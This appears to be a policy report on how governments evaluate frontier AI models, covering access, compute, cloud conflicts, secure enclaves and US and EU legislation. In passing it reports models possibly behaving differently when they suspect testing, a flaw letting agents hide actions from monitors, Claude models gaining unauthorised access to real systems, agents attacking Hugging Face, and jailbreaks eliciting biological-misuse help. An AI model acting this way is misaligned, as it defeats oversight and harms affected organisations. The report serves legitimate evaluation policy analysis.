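A lab can decline to supply its next model wherever the test runs. In Britain, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a lab refuses access before release, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The lab bears the commercial loss if someone steals its weights from a government machine, so it has good reason to ask who guards that machine.

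### When the lab runs the model

A closed model usually stays with the lab during testing, which limits testers in ways that more GPUs would not fix. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would secretly sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage by GPT-5 or by three of Anthropic's Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5.

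AISI could read the Claude models' full reasoning but not GPT-5's. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, and the suspicion may appear only in its reasoning. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36% of cases and the early Opus 4.5 in 17%. GPT-5 never mentioned it in the text AISI could see, but AISI couldn't tell whether GPT-5 had no such suspicions or expressed them only in its hidden reasoning.

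For one comparison, the researchers had to use the released Opus 4.5 instead of the early version because of "availability issues". They expected this to make little difference because the two versions had scored similarly on related measures. But a tester with its own copy of the early version could have kept using it until the work was finished.

AISI also relied on an Anthropic model, Sonnet 4.5, to play the user and simulate the results of the tested model's actions throughout the study, because it had done this best in early trials. AISI could run an open-weight model in that role on its own GPUs, but the tests would probably be somewhat less realistic.

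One account of this study says it ran on Isambard-AI. The paper doesn't mention that machine or any other hardware, and the availability problem suggests that Anthropic hosted its own model.

### Proving which model answered

A tester who uses a lab's interface has to trust the lab about which model is answering. The lab could send the tester's questions to a better-behaved version than the one its customers get. In November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that could make this substitution detectable. The lab publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, then attaches to each answer a zero-knowledge proof that anyone with the fingerprint, the question and the answer can check.

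Checking a FlashProve inference proof doesn't require a GPU. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that an ordinary processor can check a proof covering 1,024 tokens in about 20 seconds. But producing the proof for a Meta model with 400 billion parameters took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

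A lab wouldn't pay that for every customer, but an evaluator could collect all the answers and then ask for proofs of a random 1%. This would add roughly 70% to 95% to the computing cost of the test, which is affordable when the test costs a few thousand dollars. The lab would have to generate every answer in the restricted way the proof covers, without the usual random choices between likely words.

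FlashProve isn't ready for testing frontier models, mainly because it handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). A single answer to a hard question can be ten times as long, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens. But the method has improved quickly. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Meta model, while FlashProve would take about nine seconds on one H100.

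### What reviewers learn from a lab's files

Some of the most useful outside reviews have involved little or no testing of models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that in July 2026 there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training.

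The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. Because of these examples, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government could have run the finished models on 100,000 GPUs without learning this, because the examples were in Anthropic's files.

A review like this depends on what the company chose to write down, and METR called this one "relatively lightweight". A government with the weights could add its own tests. However, METR doubted that the methods in Anthropic's report would detect a higher level of risk. Those methods would have the same weakness on a government cluster, so better tests would help more than a second set of machines.

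METR got much more access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, and METR also interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The data included test scores for unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

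METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says it is plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A regulator with a large cluster could estimate the pace of progress by testing each public release, but it would be months behind and would have to guess how much of the work AI had done.

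Collecting records for an outsider can also reveal problems to the lab itself. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests that a setup error had connected to the internet. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a batch that its first search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

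Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. If those transcripts averaged 10,000 tokens, an assumed figure, an outside reviewer would need about 26,000 GPU-hours, at a cost of around $70,000, to read them again with the illustrative trillion-parameter model. A regulator could rent that much compute, but it would need Anthropic's permission or a legal order to get the transcripts.

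### Who can edit the findings

Reviewers who work from a lab's files often have to let the lab decide what they publish. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review but removed nothing from it. It removed a good deal from the November work. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing the details would help other companies speed up too.

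OpenAI's terms were tighter in a pilot that ran from July 21 to August 11. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study the software that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers saw internal code and documents, but were escorted on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

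Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted looser terms for a pilot assessment that METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They had no right to approve the final report. The reviewers' independence in these cases depended mostly on the contract. A public cluster would not have given METR the right to publish, though it would have replaced some of the free tokens that labs give METR.

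A government could set better terms by law, letting a lab remove trade secrets but requiring the published report to state how much is missing and whether the omissions affect the conclusions. METR already had the right to disclose both in its November review.

### Renting from companies with a stake in the result

Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three largest cloud companies, all build AI models. Amazon and Google have also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the latter's reorganisation in October 2025. If CAISI tested Claude on Amazon's cloud and found it dangerous, Amazon could lose money as an investor in Anthropic and as its supplier. If CAISI moved the test to Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic would be trusting its model weights to a part-owner of its biggest rival.

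A cloud company probably wouldn't falsify a regulator's test, because getting caught would be ruinous and an evaluator could repeat the run elsewhere and compare the results. A more realistic concern is that the company could learn from the regulator's usage, even without reading the questions, that a new model had arrived and how long the tests were taking. An employee with control of the servers might be able to read the questions too. The company could also give the regulator low priority when GPUs were scarce.

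Contracts and encryption can reduce these risks. If a model's weights are public, an evaluator could also run the same tests on two rival clouds and compare the results. Hosting a large model for two weeks costs about $22,000, so using both clouds would cost about $44,000. If the weights are secret, using a second host would create another copy that could be stolen.

Smaller cloud companies don't build frontier models, but many depend on the labs' business. CoreWeave, one of the biggest, had contracts with OpenAI worth up to $22.4 billion by September 2025. A regulator could hire a provider that doesn't serve the labs, but it might struggle to find one with enough modern GPUs and adequate security.

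Governments can rent machines even for classified work. In December 2022, the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to provide cloud services at every level of classification, under a contract worth up to $9 billion. All four companies have a financial interest in at least one frontier lab. Oracle, for example, supplies computing power to OpenAI. The conflict of interest is therefore hardest to avoid in the tests that need the most secrecy, which is a good argument for a small government-owned cluster.

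### Letting each side keep its secrets

If neither side could see the other's secrets, it would matter much less who owned the machine. This is the aim of secure enclaves, the protected areas of a processor that OpenMined tried out with Anthropic and UK AISI. In outline, a test works like this:

1. The lab and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test.
2. The chip loads the program into its protected area and issues a signed statement of exactly what it has loaded.
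3. Each side checks the statement. The lab then sends its weights and the evaluator sends its questions, both encrypted so that only the protected area can unlock them.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed to share.

Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from earlier kinds of enclave. A frontier model runs on a dozen or more GPUs, so the protection has to cover the connections between them as well as each chip. Because both sides must approve the program in advance, the method suits a fixed set of questions much better than open-ended white-box research, in which researchers choose each experiment based on earlier findings.

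CAISI is also working on ways to test AI systems when the data, models or benchmarks have to stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces a joint research agreement on this with OpenMined, a nonprofit. OpenMined already makes PySyft, a tool that lets researchers analyse private data without seeing or copying it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*.

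A tool of this kind might be more useful for checking a lab's records than for testing its models. A regulator could write a program that counts how often agents tried to get around their monitors, and the lab could run it on its transcripts and return only the count. But reviewers who see only totals can't notice something odd in a transcript and follow it up, which is how people often find problems that nobody thought to count.

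These methods are still at the research stage. No published evaluation of a leading closed model appears to have used an enclave to keep both the weights and the questions secret. A government that expects to run classified tests in the next year or two can't rely on them, though it would be sensible to choose GPUs that support enclaves when it buys or rents.

### Models that anyone can download

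Testers have the most freedom with open-weight models. They can choose the version, keep it indefinitely, retrain it, inspect its internals and publish the results without asking the developer. The developer never sees the test questions. Other researchers can download the same file and repeat the work, so mistakes are more likely to be found.

Before a model's weights are public, extra GPUs may not help an evaluator, as UK AISI and CAISI found with Kimi K3. Once the weights are public, an evaluator mainly needs GPUs and skilled staff, but it doesn't have to own the GPUs. Public weights don't need protection from theft, so the evaluator can rent from almost any cloud provider. CAISI ran its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented machines.

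If a government waits to test a model until the developer publishes its weights, it can warn people that the model is dangerous, but the developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. To test the model before release, the government needs the developer's cooperation, just as it does with a closed model.

Open models are also a partial guide to closed ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro was only four to seven months behind the best closed models in UK AISI's hacking tests, and researchers can examine it in detail to develop white-box tests and measure how much additional training improves its abilities. But they can't check a claim about a particular closed model this way, because its training and safeguards may be quite different.

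### Where owning the machines helps

No published evaluation of a frontier model seems to have required state-owned hardware. AISI's study of poisoned training data ran partly on Isambard-AI, but rented GPUs could have done the same work. Classified tests are the most likely exception, but governments reveal little about how they run them, so outsiders can't tell whether any have needed a state-owned machine.

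The case for state ownership is strongest for these tests on closed models. The lab shouldn't see the questions, the evaluator needs the weights, and the approved commercial clouds belong to companies with a stake in the industry. A government building with a few hundred GPUs avoids all three problems if it is secure enough for the lab to hand over its weights.

Ownership also protects against GPU shortages, but a reserved share of a public machine or a contract for guaranteed capacity would give similar protection and might cost less.

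Britain has more to gain from owning the machines it uses for testing than the United States does. The largest cloud companies are American, so an American order could disrupt British tests on their machines, much as export controls interrupted British access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. Even with its own machines, the British government would need American labs to send it newer models, and a lab could require it to delete the old ones.

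A government that hosts a model knows which weights it is testing, but not whether the lab's public service uses the same ones. For now, an evaluator can check by sending the same few hundred prompts to its own copy and to the public service. Filters and random variation will cause some differences, but a large one would be a reason to ask the lab to explain. The evaluator could make this comparison for a few dollars on any machine that holds the weights.

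## What has limited government evaluators since 2023

Government evaluators have spent three years testing models with little compute, few legal powers and access that companies can withdraw. More GPUs would have changed the outcome in very few publicly documented cases. More often, evaluators couldn't get access to the model in time, or they tested it and nobody had to act on the results.

### Two institutes without legal powers

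Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in the same week of November 2023. Neither institute could demand access to a model or block its release. An executive order that President Biden had signed days earlier gave the American institute some help at first by requiring developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the institute a mandate more focused on national security and foreign models, according to the Institute for Progress.

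The American institute signed its first access agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Each company agreed to supply its major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements left out other frontier companies and didn't provide for public reporting of the tests. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

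CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* counted more than 30 models tested since the institute's founding. These totals aren't comparable, because one model can go through several evaluations. Neither total shows how thorough the tests were.

AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, though the work was getting harder. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a method that unlocked help with biological misuse on one model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. CAISI has published more about how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, but it has also found security flaws in American products. In September 2025, OpenAI credited it with discovering two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take over the computer the agent was using. The attack worked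 about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within a business day.

By mid-2026, Britain's AISI was well ahead of CAISI at this kind of work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

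Staffing is a better explanation for the difference than compute, because people find holes in a model's safeguards mainly by writing prompts and studying the replies, which takes a lot of expert time and few GPUs. Compute could still explain part of the difference, since AISI has priority on Britain's public supercomputers and CAISI rents what it needs. The companies' documents are an imperfect measure, because companies choose what to include and CAISI may have reported classified findings privately.

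AISI also has more influence over its own government than CAISI does, although it has no more legal power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer reports that AISI works with other agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre and that its findings inform regulators. But the British government hasn't publicly blocked a frontier model, so nobody knows how much weight ministers would give AISI's results in a decision as contentious as the American ones of 2026.

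### The surprise in April 2026

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on its own. The Institute for Progress says the government was largely unprepared despite more than a year of warnings. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the country's power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model weeks after its release.

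CISA needed an account and permission to use Mythos Preview. Without the model's weights, it couldn't have run the model itself, no matter how many GPUs it owned. The 2024 agreement between Anthropic and NIST covered new models, but an agreement with one agency doesn't automatically give the rest of the government access.

More staff might have made the jump in AI models' abilities less surprising. The Institute for Progress says that there were too few experts to brief policymakers often, and that the briefings tended to be general and sanitised. Tracking how quickly models improve at hacking costs thousands of dollars in tokens per model, which even CAISI could afford. Someone then has to interpret the trend and persuade officials to prepare for it.

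That month, the White House also removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reported that people attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. A testing body whose director can be removed within a week for political reasons will struggle to recruit, whatever equipment it has.

### The May agreements

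In May, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These and earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the US government early access to models from five major labs, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, but not to Meta's.

This was the year's clearest improvement in access, and CAISI achieved it without a large cluster. The agreements were still voluntary, and they gave its staff more work, since they now had five companies' releases to test. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the new agreements without explaining why. The removal didn't necessarily end the agreements, but outsiders could no longer read the department's account of what the companies had promised.

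### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process for models with advanced hacking abilities:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is above it and therefore a "covered frontier model".
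2. A developer that takes part can ask whether a model still in development will count. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work, so the agency that had no access to Mythos Preview in April now has a formal role. NIST is only one of the bodies they must consult, and the order doesn't mention CAISI. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR Group, the May draft didn't list the Secretary of Commerce among the people to consult.

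The same analysis reports that the May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and that some industry officials wanted 14. The length of this window affects how many GPUs an evaluator needs. For the test with a thousand attempts at week-long tasks, which takes about 280,000 GPU-hours, the numbers would be:

| Access before release | GPUs needed to finish the test |
|---|---|
| 90 days (May draft) | about 130 |
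| 30 days (signed order) | about 390 |
| 14 days (some industry officials) | about 830 |

The total compute, and so the rental cost, is the same in each case. A longer period lets the government run the test on a smaller cluster and gives its staff more time to read the transcripts. The White House roughly tripled the size of the cluster this test would need when it cut the period from 90 days to 30.

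The order provides no computing facilities or new money. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear what resources the agencies will have for the benchmark. The NSA has large computing centres, so it may not need more, but the government hasn't said where the tests will run. The service also warns that companies may decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. More GPUs could help with a short review, but they wouldn't get companies to take part.

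### Decisions in June that barely used the tests

The order explicitly avoided compulsory licensing. But later in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

CAISI had only a minor role in these decisions, although it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the controls. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the blocked Anthropic model days before it went offline, and that the centre's new head, Chris Fall, was briefed on the model's capabilities. The decision came out of a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, including former AI czar David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Fall held technical meetings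 with the company and officials, but the tests seem to have had little effect on the outcome.

The government had the power to stop a model, but the officials using that power had no obligation to consult the people who had tested it. A cluster a hundred times larger would have given CAISI more results, but officials could still have ignored them. More time might have helped a little, because a detailed report finished before the argument began would have been harder to overlook than tests from the previous few days.

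CAISI lost some influence over public opinion in the same month, when the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. The ban apparently wasn't complete, since CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI came out in July. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, so publishing that report was less likely to embarrass an American company. Customers, researchers and Congress can't use unpublished results to put pressure on a lab, however much testing capacity CAISI has.

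### The August framework and the autumn accord

The US administration finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities by the August deadline. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that, according to a White House official, talks on the next steps had begun. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The framework would probably not have prevented this, because it is designed to give the government access to models shortly before release, and OpenAI was still testing the agents internally. To catch such problems, the government would need access to what labs do internally.

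The classified benchmark also makes the government's own tests hard to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities, technical staff and Defense Department contracts, and don't depend on money from AI companies. This would take some extra time, but the government could get a second opinion without building another secure site.

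On September 29, the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board review, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that President Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The signatories included Meta, which had not been part of CAISI's May agreements.

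The president then set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said in October that it was considering how the government could verify companies' claims for itself. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the task force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Outside audits add reviewers quickly and use little government compute, but they leave most of the checking to firms that the labs choose and pay.

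### What the bills would change

By early December, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI and a narrower bill to give CAISI a basis in statute. None had become law. The table compares them with the executive order and the EU's AI Act.

| Measure | Who would test or assess | Must companies cooperate? | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, with the NSA deciding which models are covered | No | Nobody, under this order |
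| AI Security and Innovation Act (June text) | A centre inside NIST | No | Nobody |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Licensed private organisations | Yes, if they are among the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Yes | The government, which would have to approve each advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | The Commerce Secretary |
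| EU AI Act | The AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | Yes, on request | The European Commission |

The narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would deal with some of the problems of 2026. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the centre's director a place in White House discussions of AI policy and let the director send findings straight to the National Security Council. The director could also publish an evaluation at their own discretion. The centre could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, at salaries up to the vice president's.

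However, the same text would keep the centre's agreements voluntary and give it no power to regulate. Information a company shared could not become public without the company's consent, and no level of government could use it to regulate the related activity. A lab might share more under those terms, but if CAISI learned of a serious danger by reading a lab's confidential files, a regulator might have to prove the danger from other evidence.

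According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of the package's bills that cleared the House Science Committee had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so the new Congress may prefer stronger measures.

As introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give private assessors much better access than CAISI has. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed assessor. Assessors could request unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems. They would report at least every six months and describe any limits on their access. Licence applicants would have to explain their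 methods and their staff's qualifications, but not how much compute they had.

The bill would also connect testing to the power to stop a model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), an assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for 90 days at a time on a full written finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. These orders would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. If the administration had blocked Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under such a law, it would have needed evidence that could withstand a challenge from Anthropic, and CAISI's tests would have mattered much more.

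Trahan has since revised the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, partly because it would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use. That could have brought in outside testers before the Hugging Face attack. It would also reduce the need for government GPUs if the evaluators could run their tests on the labs' machines.

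The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require companies to limit how quickly their models improve, or how much they put into developing them. If CAISI used this power to limit training compute, it would need reliable records of the labs' GPU-hours to check compliance, and perhaps enough GPUs to re-run samples of training. Most of the act's measures would take effect after 18 months, which would give CAISI time to prepare if Congress provided the money.

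A government that tests models itself needs more compute than one that supervises private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry. But neither the executive order nor the AI Security and Innovation Act provides computing facilities for evaluators, and the official summary of the July FRONTIER Act doesn't mention any. CAISI could pay for compute from its general budget, but would have to take the money from other work, such as hiring.

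### Europe's power to demand a model

Unlike the British and American institutes, the European Commission has legal authority to evaluate general-purpose models. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, its AI Office can do so when the developer's documents don't settle whether a model complies with the law, or when it is investigating a risk that could affect the whole EU. An independent scientific panel can prompt such an investigation by issuing a warning. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code.

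A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The law scheduled these powers to begin in August 2026, a year after the main duties for developers of general-purpose models.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the AI Office authority to evaluate general-purpose AI models but doesn't specify whose computers it will use. This makes little difference for API tests, because the model runs on the developer's machines. If the office obtained a model's weights for white-box tests, it would need a secure cluster. The AI Factories are unlikely to provide one because they have many outside users.

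### Whether governments have attempted only the cheaper tests

The record of government evaluations is biased towards the view that compute doesn't matter much, because it consists almost entirely of tests that governments had the resources to run. If an evaluator drops an experiment at the planning stage because it would need 5,000 GPUs, no failed test appears in the record. Neither AISI nor CAISI publishes a list of tests it has abandoned for lack of compute.

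Evaluators also did not make some inexpensive improvements. For example, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a small token budget on its hacking tasks. At AISI's average cost per run, giving a model 50 million tokens for each of five attempts at 70 tasks would cost around $3,500. A body that can rent servers for a trillion-parameter model can afford that, so a shortage of GPUs probably doesn't explain the smaller budget. Limited staff time or a wish to compare results with earlier tests could be better explanations.

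Re-running samples of a lab's training could use up most of CAISI's annual compute budget. The method also depends on hashes that the lab makes during training, which neither British nor American law requires. A government would therefore need the lab's cooperation before it could use a cluster for these checks.

The objection is strongest for research that governments can do without the labs, such as training many models to compare safeguards. An experiment with 50 models of 70 billion parameters each would need roughly ten times the yearly compute budget of the equipped CAISI. A shortage of compute does stop this kind of research, and evaluators may be missing problems that only appear in larger models.

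Britain is a partial test of the objection, because AISI has priority on Isambard-AI and access to far more compute than CAISI. AISI has used the machine for research on poisoned training data, which supports the view that more compute leads to more ambitious work. But its published evaluations of closed frontier models consist mostly of questions, red-teaming and agent tasks that it could run through an API. If compute had been the only obstacle to deeper checks, AISI would probably have published more white-box tests of those models. This evidence is fairly weak, because AISI doesn't disclose how many GPU-hours it gets and some of its work may be secret.

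Compute could quickly become the main limit if legislators solved the other problems. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release, but would let the developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Such a law would constrain companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. If CAISI had 256 GPUs and a 30-day deadline, for example, it would not finish the thousand attempts at week-long tasks before the company could release the model.
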